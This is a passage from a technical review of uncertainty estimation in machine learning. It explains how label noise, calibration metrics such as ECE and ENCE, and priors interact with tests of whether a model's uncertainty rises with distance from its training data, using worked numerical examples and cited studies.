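| Average uncertainty, ambiguous cases | 4 | 5 |
| Share of ambiguous cases | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Average uncertainty, all cases | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Uncertainty rises with distance among both the clear and the ambiguous cases, but the overall average falls because most of the near cases are ambiguous. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

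### How label noise can reverse the result

Noise can cause the same reversal within a single prediction, because total variance is the sum of epistemic and aleatoric variance:

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric variance | 4 | 1 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total variance | 4.5 | 3 |

Epistemic variance quadruples while total variance falls by a third, so a distance-aware model would fail a test on total variance. A model that isn't distance-aware could also pass. If aleatoric variance were 1 near the training data and 4 far from it, a model with a constant epistemic variance of 0.5 would pass because its total variance would rise from 1.5 to 4.5.

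Noise that is equal everywhere doesn't change the order of the total variances, but it makes their rise with distance harder to see. With an aleatoric variance of 100 at every input, the total would rise only from 100.5 to 102. Small errors in the estimated noise could then be larger than that rise.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar problem for classifiers. Many photographs in ImageNet show objects from several classes, so more than one label can be right. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were much less certain about these ambiguous photographs than about others from the same source. Uncertainty separated the ambiguous photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

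### Testing the epistemic part alone

The obvious remedy is to run the distance test on epistemic uncertainty alone. In a regression ensemble, each network predicts a value and a noise variance. The average noise variance is the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of the predicted values is the epistemic estimate. For classifiers, the epistemic estimate is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

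For example, if two networks give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both networks give 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric.

*probly* (2026), a paper on a software library of uncertainty methods, follows this approach. It computes epistemic uncertainty for a network trained on ImageNet and reports separate AUROCs for two near and two far image collections.

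But noise also affects epistemic uncertainty, since noisy data teach a model less. Suppose a Gaussian process starts with a variance of 1 and observes n outcomes at the same input, each with noise variance σ². The epistemic variance left at that input is

σ² / (σ² + n)

With ten observations and a noise variance of 40, this is 0.8. In the earlier example with a single noise-free observation, the variance one length scale away was only 0.63. An input with ten noisy training points at the same location can therefore have higher epistemic uncertainty than an input some distance from one noise-free point, and a correct model would fail the distance test on this pair.

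Comparing two estimators can help to explain why epistemic uncertainty rises with distance. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) tested one that allows the noise to vary between inputs and another that assumes equal noise everywhere. Both could detect missing training examples, but only the first detected noisy training labels. If epistemic uncertainty rises with distance under both estimators, missing data is the more likely explanation.

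*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) proposes a different check. It replaces 10 to 50 percent of the training labels with random ones and divides the percentage rise in epistemic uncertainty by the percentage rise in aleatoric uncertainty. The paper treats a ratio above 0.3 as a sign that noise has substantially contaminated the epistemic estimate. This threshold looks too strict. In the Gaussian process example with 100 observations, doubling the noise variance from 1 to 2 raises the epistemic variance from 0.0099 to 0.0196, or 98 percent, so a model whose estimates are exactly right would have a ratio of 0.98.

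The size of the training set matters too. Li, Lu and colleagues fitted a Bayesian output layer to a trained network and found that it became worse at detecting new classes as they added training data. The extra data reduced the layer's uncertainty even for inputs unlike any in the training set, as with variance starvation in SNGP.

### How well models separate the two parts

Many models produce epistemic and aleatoric estimates that are hard to tell apart. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) discusses a deep ensemble trained on ImageNet whose two estimates were almost perfectly correlated. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the Spearman correlation reached 0.91 for one model, even though the researchers used a different method for each estimate. By contrast, *Calibrated Decomposition of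 Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports absolute correlations between 0.01 and 0.08 for object detectors.

A high correlation between the two estimates does not prove that a method has failed, because the true quantities may also be correlated. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that errs mostly on ambiguous inputs. Wizgall and colleagues generated outcomes from known distributions, so they could measure the true correlation between noise variance and the spread of the plausible functions, which averaged 0.42. The correlation between their deep ensemble's two estimates was 0.36, close to the true value, while for one tree-based method it was 1.00.

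Agreement with the true values is more informative. Across the 17 methods, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty had Spearman correlations with the true values of 0.42 to 0.86. For epistemic uncertainty, the part that a distance test needs, the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.69.

One reason is that models mistake their own errors for noise. A network that learns a noise variance from the gaps between its predictions and the outcomes can't tell which part of a gap is its own fault, so

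learned noise variance = true noise variance + (systematic error)²

If the true noise variance is 1 and every network in an ensemble is wrong by 2 in the same direction, the ensemble estimates an aleatoric variance of 5 and an epistemic variance of 0. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, demonstrate this effect with a function that oscillates quickly where data are sparse and noise is low. A deep ensemble smoothed over the oscillations and estimated high noise and low epistemic uncertainty there. A distance test that used only the epistemic part would have ignored the aleatoric part, where the error appeared.

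The same happens when there is no noise, as in NVIDIA's airflow simulations. The molecular energies in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* also come from deterministic calculations. On all four test sets, the epistemic estimate from ensembles trained from scratch was worse at identifying large errors than the aleatoric estimate.

Aleatoric estimates can also respond to a shift. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of facial expressions, the epistemic estimate detected altered images with an average AUROC of 0.599, and the aleatoric estimate with 0.587. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) used aleatoric scores to detect corrupted photographs. For an ordinary classifier, a detection score similar to the AUROC rose from 56 to 75 percent as the corruption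 grew more severe. Some of this rise may be correct, since corruption makes images more ambiguous and aleatoric estimates are meant to measure ambiguity.

Repeated labels for the same input make it possible to separate label noise more cleanly from what the model doesn't know. Compare a fair coin with a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. For both, the best prediction for the first throw is a 50 percent chance of heads. If that throw lands heads, the best prediction for the second stays at 50 percent for the fair coin but rises to 100 percent for the other. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) applies this idea by training models on pairs of outcomes for the same input. The paper shows that with only one outcome per input, a model can learn its total uncertainty but can't divide it into these two parts without further assumptions.

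For most data sets, the safest approach is to report the distance test separately for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If only the aleatoric estimate rises, the tester should check whether the far inputs are noisier before concluding that the model isn't distance-aware.

### Controlling for error with a partial correlation

Another approach is to ask whether uncertainty still rises with distance among inputs with the same error. A partial rank correlation estimates this from three Spearman correlations. Let u stand for uncertainty, d for distance and e for the size of the error:

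partial correlation = (r_ud − r_ue × r_de) / √((1 − r_ue²)(1 − r_de²))

Suppose uncertainty has a rank correlation of 0.5 with distance and 0.7 with error, and distance has a rank correlation of 0.6 with error. The partial correlation between uncertainty and distance, controlling for error, is then (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.08 / 0.57 = 0.14. The same number comes from fitting one straight line that predicts the uncertainty ranks from the error ranks and another that predicts the distance ranks from the error ranks, then correlating the residuals.

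A low partial correlation doesn't show that the model lacks distance awareness, even though it suggests that most of the original correlation of 0.5 comes from far inputs having larger errors. Controlling for error may remove part of distance's effect on uncertainty, because lack of data causes larger errors and a good model's uncertainty rises for the same reason. In a Bayesian model with correct assumptions, epistemic variance equals the expected squared gap between the prediction and the true function, so holding that gap constant removes the rise that the test should detect.

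Total uncertainty has the same problem. Suppose a near and a far input both have an expected squared error of 4. The near one might have an aleatoric variance of 3.5 and an epistemic variance of 0.5, and the far one might have 2 of each. A correct model gives a total variance of 4 for both. So among inputs with equal expected error, a correct model's total uncertainty can't rise with distance, even if its epistemic uncertainty does.

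Controlling for error can also remove too little of the correlation between uncertainty and distance, because testers usually observe only one error per input, and its size is partly chance. Suppose uncertainty and distance each have a correlation of 0.8 with expected error and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and controlling for expected error correctly reduces it to zero. But if a single observed error has a correlation of only 0.5 with expected error, its correlations with uncertainty and distance are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Controlling for observed error then reduces the correlation only from 0.64 to (0.64 − 0.16)/0.84 = 0.57.

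A single error can be a very noisy measure of expected error. In *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, Xiong, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues (2024) tested models on synthetic data whose noise varied with the input. The Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error fell toward zero as the test set grew to 65,536 points, although the models had learned the noise levels fairly well. Even the exact noise levels should give a correlation of only about 0.5 on this data set, which would still make a single error a poor substitute for expected error, but chance alone doesn't explain a correlation of zero.

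These two problems push the result in opposite directions, so a partial correlation of 0.14 is hard to interpret by itself. Better controls are causes of difficulty that don't depend on the training set, such as known measurement noise or disagreement between human labelers. *STAMP* (2026), a paper on predicting accuracy after a shift, similarly controls for accuracy on the original data, which the shift cannot have affected. With this control, its score still had partial correlations between 0.66 and 0.94 with accuracy on the shifted data on five image collections.

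### Comparing models with different accuracy

Accuracy also complicates comparisons between models, because high confidence may remain justified farther from the data when a model is more accurate. For example, suppose two Gaussian processes have each observed one noise-free outcome. One has a length scale of 1 and the other has a length scale of 3, which corresponds to a function that changes more slowly.

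| Distance | Variance, length scale 1 | Variance, length scale 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

If the true function changes slowly, the second model predicts better and its lower variance is correct. If the function changes quickly, the same variance is too low. The tester can't tell which is the case from the uncertainties alone.

Pretraining can produce such differences. In the study of molecular energies, ensembles pretrained on 50,000 fast calculations had smaller errors on unfamiliar molecules than ensembles trained only on 5,000 slow ones, so lower uncertainty on those molecules would be appropriate. The pretraining data also count as training data, so some molecules that look far from the 5,000 may be close to the 50,000.

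The cleanest comparison keeps the predictions fixed and changes only the uncertainty method. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) comes close to this by applying its own method and an alternative, SCOD, to the same trained networks, which predicted the motion of simulated robots. For detecting robots that moved at random, its own method had an average AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.512 for SCOD. Differences in the original training can't explain this gap.

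If the predictions differ, the tester can compare how each model ranks inputs by confidence with the best ranking possible given its errors. A perfect ranking puts every correct prediction ahead of every error, so a classifier that is right on 80 of 100 inputs would be 100 percent accurate on the 80 where it is most confident. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) measures how far a model's accuracy on its most confident predictions falls below this limit. The gap widened as the researchers corrupted images more heavily, so the uncertainty estimates became worse at identifying errors even after allowing for the drop in accuracy.

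Paplhám and colleagues put such comparisons on a common scale. They accept the inputs with the lowest uncertainty first and plot the average error as they accept more. The area under this curve is lower when the model is accurate and when uncertainty orders the errors well. To isolate the ordering, they compute

normalized area = (area − best possible area) / (area for random order − best possible area)

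The result is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one, whatever the model's average error. They also apply the formula to regret, which is the model's extra error relative to the best possible predictor. They estimate regret from images that many people labeled. Regret excludes errors due to ambiguous images, so it matches epistemic uncertainty better than ordinary error does.

Normalization corrects for how many errors a model makes, but not for which inputs it gets wrong. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth et al., 2022) warns that a method can improve its score by making the classifier worse in ways that are easy to detect. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10 of 100 inputs, and a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a correct one in 60 percent of pairs. If the classifier then also gets the 10 most uncertain inputs wrong, all of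 which it previously got right, the AUROC for detecting errors rises from 0.60 to 0.84, even though the uncertainties are unchanged and the classifier makes twice as many errors.

### Matching, stratifying and plotting error

Stratifying means dividing the test inputs into groups of similar difficulty, running the distance test within each group and averaging the results. In the medical example, uncertainty rises by 1 from near to far inputs in both the clear and the ambiguous cases. Weighting the two groups equally gives averages of 2.5 near and 3.5 far, which removes the reversal.

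An overall average can hide large differences between hard and easy inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested methods that return a set of possible labels, meant to include the true one 90 percent of the time. With 10 percent of the inputs shifted, a standard method's sets included the true label exactly 90 percent of the time overall, but only 46.5 percent of the time on hard inputs and 99.4 percent on easy ones. Its sets were only slightly larger for the hard inputs, averaging 1.4 labels instead of 1.2.

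In matching, the tester pairs each far input with a near input of similar difficulty and compares their uncertainties. They have to discard inputs without a partner, so the result doesn't apply to far inputs that are harder than every near one.

Both methods need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the tested model. If the tester matches inputs on the model's own accuracy, the comparison will exclude many of the far inputs that the model gets wrong for lack of data, which are where its uncertainty should be highest. Disagreement between human labelers is a better measure. So is the error of a separate reference model trained on plenty of data from both the near and far sources, because its remaining errors mostly reflect noise.

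Matching inputs on distance tests what else a method detects. In the wine experiment, the ranking of the 17 methods by how well they detected red wine closely agreed with their ranking by true epistemic uncertainty. After Wizgall and colleagues matched the wines on distance, the agreement fell to about the level expected by chance. Detecting unfamiliar inputs was therefore a good measure of epistemic uncertainty only when those inputs were also far from the training data.

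A simpler precaution is to plot average error and average uncertainty against distance, using the same bins for both. Averaging also reduces the noise from single errors. With 100 inputs in a bin and normally distributed errors of equal spread, the average squared error has a standard error of about 14 percent. If error climbs while uncertainty stays flat, the model fails to signal a real loss of accuracy. If both are flat, the model may generalize well over that range, and the tester needs inputs from farther out. If uncertainty climbs while error stays flat, the model may be more cautious than these inputs require, but it could still be distance-aware. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) plots a similar pair of curves, showing the width of its predicted ranges and how often they contain the true value.

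### Scores based on correctness

Some benchmarks score uncertainty only by how well it separates wrong predictions from correct ones. This score can fall when a distance-aware model becomes more accurate. Suppose a classifier assigns the same low uncertainty to each of 100 near inputs and the same high uncertainty to each of 100 far inputs, and it classifies 95 of the near inputs correctly.

| Far inputs the classifier gets right | AUROC, near versus far | AUROC, wrong versus correct |
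|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 85 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 95 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The uncertainties are identical in all three rows. As accuracy on the far inputs improves, the score for detecting errors falls to chance level, because most of the high-uncertainty predictions are now correct.

Several recent methods and benchmarks treat high uncertainty as a fault when the model handles a shifted input correctly. Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, use a loss that penalizes uncertain but correct predictions on deliberately altered images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses full-spectrum benchmarks, which count altered images of known classes as familiar, so a method loses points for flagging them. *TrustLoRA* (2025) aims to reject only the shifted images that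 a classifier gets wrong, and notes that the correctly classified ones are hard to distinguish from images of new classes. None of these papers measures how much such scoring lowers the scores of distance-aware models.

A comparison by Jaeger and colleagues offers indirect evidence that a method can detect errors well without being distance-aware. They scored methods by how well they prevented undetected errors across many kinds of shift, and the best overall was the ordinary classifier's own top-class probability, which isn't designed to track distance.

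Researchers disagree about whether a model should be uncertain on shifted inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that people often want a model to handle a noisy image or scans from a new hospital, not just flag them. When they trained a classifier to be uncertain on a set of unrelated images, its accuracy on shifted versions of familiar classes fell by more than 10 percent. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) replies that some shifts remove information the model needs, and that the model should reject those inputs.

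If an expert has to spend time on every flagged input, it is reasonable to penalize a model for flagging inputs it gets right. A distance test should not apply this penalty, because a correct answer far from the training data may be luck, and the model's uncertainty should reflect what that data could support.

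## What do calibration measures check, and when do they disagree with a distance test?

Calibration measures check whether a model's stated uncertainty matches how often, or by how much, its predictions are wrong. A model can do well on these measures and badly on a distance test, or the reverse, because calibration measures don't use distance from the training data and a distance test doesn't use outcomes. Disagreement isn't always the model's fault, because if predictions don't get worse with distance, no model can be perfectly calibrated at every distance and also become more uncertain farther from the data.

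### Three common measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure for classifiers. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if a share p of the predictions it makes with confidence p is correct, where confidence usually means the probability of the top class. Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so ECE groups predictions with similar confidence into bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

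Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are correct. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues used ECE in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) to show that the deep classifiers of the time were overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later network families are both accurate and well calibrated.

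The counterpart for regression is the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), which Levi, Gispan and colleagues proposed in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) after finding a flaw in an older measure. That measure checks whether 10 percent of outcomes fall below the predicted 10th percentile, 20 percent below the 20th, and so on. Levi and colleagues built a model whose stated spread was a random number unrelated to the outcome, and it passed perfectly because its overly wide and overly narrow predictions balanced out over the whole data set.

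ENCE limits this kind of cancellation by sorting the predictions by their stated standard deviation and dividing them into N bins of equal size. In each bin it compares the root of the mean predicted variance (RMV) with the root of the mean squared error (RMSE):

ENCE = (1/N) × sum over bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

Because of random variation, ENCE is above zero even when the uncertainties are exactly right. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) showed that for well-calibrated data, ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins, N. If the errors are normally distributed with equal spread, ENCE is about √(N/(πn)) for n predictions, which gives 5 percent for 5,000 predictions in 36 bins. ENCE values are therefore comparable only if the bins are the same. Pernot suggests computing ENCE for several values of N, fitting a straight line against √N,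 and using the line's value at zero as the estimate of calibration error. For one set of 13,885 molecules, this reduced the estimate from about 5 percent to about 2 percent.

Log loss uses no bins. For a classifier it is

log loss = −(1/n) × sum of ln(probability given to the class that occurred)

For a regression model that predicts normal distributions, log loss is the average of ½ ln(2πσ²) + e²/(2σ²) over all predictions, where σ² is the predicted variance and e is the error. Unlike ECE, log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a classifier that always returns the overall class frequencies can't get the best expected score when the true probabilities differ between inputs.

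The drawback of log loss is that it combines several things in one number. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a known result that separates them:

expected log loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The calibration loss comes from stated probabilities that are too high or too low on average. The irreducible loss comes from randomness in the outcomes. The grouping loss arises when inputs with the same stated probability have different true probabilities. For example, suppose a calibrated classifier gives each patient in a group a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60 percent of the group have cancer. Everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, while only 20 percent of the other half do.

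If the two subgroups are equally large, the log loss is 0.67, of which 0.25 is irreducible, 0.42 is grouping loss, and none is calibration loss. If the low-risk patients resemble the training data and the high-risk patients don't, the classifier badly underestimates the risk of the unfamiliar patients even though its ECE is zero.

### Three models that the tests judge differently

Suppose half of a large test set is near the training data and half is far from it. The table compares three regression models on this test set. Error sizes are root mean squares, and log loss is given as the amount above the lowest value possible with the same errors.

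| Model | True error size: near, far | Predicted error size: near, far | AUROC, near versus far | ENCE | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 3 | 2.24, 2.24 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Overconfident | 1, 3 | 0.1, 0.3 | 1.0 | 9 | 47.2 |
| Cautious | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The constant model predicts an uncertainty of √5 ≈ 2.24 everywhere. Its mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the predicted error size is right on average and ENCE is zero, although uncertainty doesn't rise with distance. This assumes that the software puts equal uncertainties into bins at random. If it keeps the file's order and the file lists all near inputs before the far ones, two bins would separate near from far, and ENCE would be 0.45.

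*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) says ENCE also captures sharpness, meaning how narrow and specific the stated uncertainties are, but the constant model is a counterexample. Levi and colleagues knew of this limitation and recommended also reporting the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the predicted error sizes divided by their mean. The coefficient is 0 for the constant model and 0.5 for the other two. But it would also be 0.5 for a model that predicted 3 near the data and 1 far from it, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty grows or shrinks with distance.

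The overconfident model ranks near and far inputs perfectly, but its errors are ten times as large as it predicts. In each bin, the gap between actual and predicted error is nine times the predicted error, so its ENCE is 9. Multiplying every predicted error by ten would reduce ENCE to zero without changing the result of the distance test.

The cautious model is equally accurate at both distances, but it predicts errors three times too large for far inputs. The near bin contributes 0 to ENCE and the far bin contributes (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67, for an average of 0.33. ENCE is much less sensitive to caution than to overconfidence, because dividing by the predicted size means an overly cautious bin can contribute at most 1. If the cautious model predicted a far error of 300 instead of 3, its ENCE would still be just under 0.5.

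Of the three measures in the table, only log loss detects a problem in all three models. But it doesn't show what the problem is, and in practice a tester doesn't know the lowest possible log loss.

ENCE can even be zero when uncertainty falls with distance while errors grow. Suppose a model uses only two predicted variances, 2.5 and 6:

| | Near inputs | Far inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance 2.5 | 25 inputs, mean squared error 1 | 75 inputs, mean squared error 3 |
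| Predicted variance 6 | 75 inputs, mean squared error 2 | 25 inputs, mean squared error 18 |
| Average predicted variance | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Average squared error | 1.75 | 6.75 |

The 100 inputs with a predicted variance of 2.5 have an average squared error of (25 × 1 + 75 × 3)/100 = 2.5, and the other 100 have an average of 6. With one bin for each variance, ENCE is zero. But the average squared error is almost four times as large far from the data, where the model is less uncertain.

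### When calibration requires uncertainty to rise

ENCE misses this reversal because it groups predictions by uncertainty. If predictions match errors at every distance separately, there is an exact link between the two kinds of test. Let V(d) be the average predicted variance at distance d, S(d) the expected squared error there, and G(d) = V(d) − S(d) the gap between them. Then

V(far) − V(near) = [S(far) − S(near)] + [G(far) − G(near)]

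If the model is calibrated at both distances, both gaps are zero, so the average variance and the squared error change by the same amount. If the variance rises but the error doesn't change, the gap must change, so the model is miscalibrated at one or both distances. For the cautious model, V rises from 1 to 9 while S stays at 1, so the gap grows from 0 to 8.

The same reasoning applies to classifiers. If average confidence matches accuracy at every distance, confidence falls exactly when accuracy does.

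Calibration can also require uncertainty to fall with distance. In the earlier example with noisy outcomes near the data, the total variance fell from 4.5 there to 3 far away, and a calibrated model has to reproduce that fall. This requirement applies to total variance, so the epistemic part can still rise.

The link also concerns averages, while most distance tests use ranks. Suppose every near input has a predicted variance of 4, while 90 percent of far inputs have a variance of 1 and the other 10 percent have a variance of 41. Average variance rises from 4 for near inputs to 5 for far ones. But only 10 percent of far inputs have a higher variance than the near inputs, so the AUROC is 0.10. If the errors match these variances, the model is calibrated at both distances and still fails the distance test.

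In *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, Pernot (2023) uses "consistency" to mean calibration among predictions with the same uncertainty, and "adaptivity" to mean calibration among inputs with the same features. ECE and ENCE test consistency. Neither property implies the other, unless the uncertainty and the feature always rise or fall together.

If a model's uncertainty is a strictly increasing function of distance from the training data, grouping inputs by uncertainty is the same as grouping them by distance. Perfect calibration at each uncertainty level then means perfect calibration at each distance. A perfectly distance-aware model can therefore be perfectly calibrated only on problems where its expected squared error grows with every increase in distance.

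Pernot's main example shows that a model can do well on one of the two properties and worse on the other. A neural network had predicted the energies of the 13,885 molecules, and its developers had recalibrated its uncertainties on separate data. On average the squared errors were 0.96 times the squared uncertainties, close to the ideal of 1, and the match was also good at most levels of uncertainty. But when Pernot sorted the molecules by mass, calibration was good in the main cluster, where the data were dense, and worse outside it. The uncertainties were probably too large for lighter molecules and slightly too small for heavier ones.

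When errors grow with distance, a method can pass both a calibration test and a distance test. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* reports that, on a data set of wines, the predicted ranges widened with distance while the share of outcomes inside them stayed roughly constant.

### Caution as a choice of prior

In the derivation, the cautious model's high uncertainty far from the data counts as an error. One can defend this uncertainty on the grounds that nobody could have known in advance that the far error would be only 1. The training data fit many functions, and the far error would have been much larger under some of them.

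*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives the theoretical basis for this reply. Standard training minimizes the average loss on inputs like the training data, so it controls calibration only on those inputs. A Bayesian model's predictions on other inputs depend on its prior, the probabilities it gave to different functions before seeing any data.

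They illustrate this with a model that considers only two functions, which differ at every input. A few observations are enough to rule one of them out. The model then has no epistemic uncertainty at any distance from the data, which is correct given its prior. The prior of a Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel keeps uncertainty high away from the data, but the priors implied by common neural network designs often don't. D'Angelo and Henning found that the uncertainty of such networks didn't reflect where the training data were, even in very wide networks for which they could do the Bayesian calculation exactly.

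A study of materials shows that a model's errors near its training data can be a poor guide to its errors far from it. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the formation energy of compounds. They excluded all compounds containing fluorine from the training data in one case, and all those containing iron in another. The table gives the mean absolute error in electron volts per atom.

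| Element left out of training | Error on familiar test compounds | Error on compounds with the left-out element |
|---|---|---|
| Fluorine | 0.036 | 1.091 |
| Iron | 0.037 | 0.064 |

The errors on familiar compounds are almost identical, but the error on fluorine compounds is 17 times the error on iron compounds. Dale and colleagues chose these elements because earlier work had shown that such networks generalize to iron but not to fluorine. A tester with only the familiar compounds could not have told the two cases apart.

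Suppose a model has to assign a typical error to points far from its training data before anyone knows whether the case is iron or fluorine, and both are equally likely. If we treat the mean absolute errors as root-mean-square errors for simplicity, the right value is √((1.091² + 0.064²)/2) = 0.77. This is 12 times the error for iron and about 30 percent below the error for fluorine, but it is calibrated over the two cases together. A model whose uncertainty looks too large on one data set may therefore have a reasonable prior.

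Some priors are still better than others. A developer can leave out many elements in turn, or look at many past shifts, and check how large the errors usually become. If far errors are nearly always small, a model that predicts large ones is too cautious. The harm mistakes would cause also matters. Liu and colleagues' worst-case argument can justify more caution than past errors alone would support, but the resulting uncertainties are no longer forecasts of the typical error.

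The fluorine result also shows the risk of recalibrating a model on familiar data. Dale and colleagues adjusted their models' uncertainties to match the errors on familiar test compounds, then applied the same adjustment to unfamiliar ones. This worked in some cases but made the uncertainties on unfamiliar compounds worse in others.

Suppose, for example, that a model predicts an error size of 1 for near inputs, where the true size is 0.1, and 3 for far inputs, where the true size is 3. Recalibration on near inputs divides every prediction by ten. This corrects the near predictions but lowers the far ones to 0.3, a tenth of the true size. The distance test gives the same score before and after recalibration.

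### Six classifiers on data with known probabilities

With real data, a tester can only estimate the true class probabilities. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, avoided this problem by generating data from formulas. Each input was a point in a plane from one of two equally common classes. The classes differed only in how far their points tended to lie from the center, so the true probability of each class depended only on that radius. The researchers made two data sets, A and B, in which the true probability behaves differently in the sparse outer region, or tail. The classes overlap so much that even a perfect classifier would be right only about 74 percent of the time.

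Each model was trained on between 250 and 10,000 points and tested on 10,000 new ones. The tails of the data begin at a radius of about 30 in data set A and 20 in data set B. Two other sets of points lay outside the data, a near set with radii from 80 to 120 and a far set with radii from 700 to 1,000.

Four of the six algorithms were based on neural networks with ReLU units:

- an ensemble of 20 networks
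- an ensemble with conflictual loss, which biases half of the networks toward each class so that they disagree where data are scarce
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network 200 times with different random parts switched off
- evidential deep learning, in which one network predicts a whole distribution over the class probability

The other two, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, were Bayesian models that don't use neural networks. The mixture model builds the joint distribution of inputs and classes from many simple components. For all six models, the uncertainty was the standard deviation of the class probability, a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

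All six algorithms were reasonably well calibrated on the test set, and their calibration improved with more training data. Outside the data, they behaved very differently:

| Algorithm | Class probability outside the data | Uncertainty outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| Network ensemble | about 1 | about 0, with one noisy exception |
| Ensemble with conflictual loss | about 1 | about 0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | about 1 | about 0 |
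| Evidential deep learning | about 1 on B, noisy around 0.9 on A | mostly about 0 |
| Gaussian process | about 0.5 | high |
| Dirichlet process mixture | about 0.5 with little training data, closer to 1 with more | high |

The networks' uncertainty also stayed flat or fell in the tails of the test set, while the Bayesian models' uncertainty rose there. Calibration on the test set therefore did not show which models would be uncertain outside it. The networks' uncertainty is low because their probabilities are extreme. If every network in an ensemble gives the same class a probability close to 1, their predictions can barely differ. The mixture model's drift toward 1 is not what its prior implies, and Grefsrud and colleagues suspect a numerical error.

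Calibration and distance awareness conflict directly in the tails of data set B. Both the true probability and the networks' predictions move toward an extreme value there, so the networks matched the true probability almost perfectly. The Bayesian models stayed closer to 0.5 and had worse calibration scores, but a distance test would rank them higher.

The networks' success on data set B was probably luck. On data set A, they first underestimated the true probability in the tail and then overestimated it. Their predictions were confident in both tails but matched the true probability in only one. A user who didn't know the formulas could not have told which data set they had, so the Bayesian models' less confident predictions were reasonable even where they scored worse.

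Grefsrud and colleagues varied the networks' size, learning rate and several other parameters to check whether these settings affected the networks' behavior. Some combinations gave higher uncertainty outside the data, but these networks mostly predicted poorly on familiar inputs too. Replacing the ReLU units with tanh units, whose output is bounded, sometimes made uncertainty rise without reducing accuracy, but not consistently across data sets or amounts of training data.

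In a further test, both classes had the same distribution, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. Evidential deep learning could predict 0.5 outside the data, but with an uncertainty close to zero. With more training data, the Gaussian process's probability stayed near 0.5, but its uncertainty fell toward zero everywhere. Only the mixture model combined a probability of 0.5 with high uncertainty outside the data. Entropy depends only on the predicted probability, so it would not distinguish the three models.

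The study covers three simple two-dimensional data sets and few of the available methods, and its authors warn against generalizing beyond them. They also chose the networks by their performance on familiar data, which favors good calibration there and ignores behavior elsewhere. They recommend that scientists build artificial data resembling their own and test their methods on it. Still, an algorithm that fails on such a simple problem needs testing before anyone relies on it for a harder one.

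### Can a model be both unbiased and cautious?

Grefsrud and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the conflict. Suppose a model has seen N outcomes at some location, of which s belong to class 1. A common way to express prior beliefs about the probability of class 1 is the Beta distribution. With a symmetric Beta(α, α) prior, the estimate is

estimated probability = (s + α) / (N + 2α)

The prior works like 2α imaginary observations, half from each class. The larger α is, the more strongly it pulls the estimate toward 0.5:

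| Observations of class 1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
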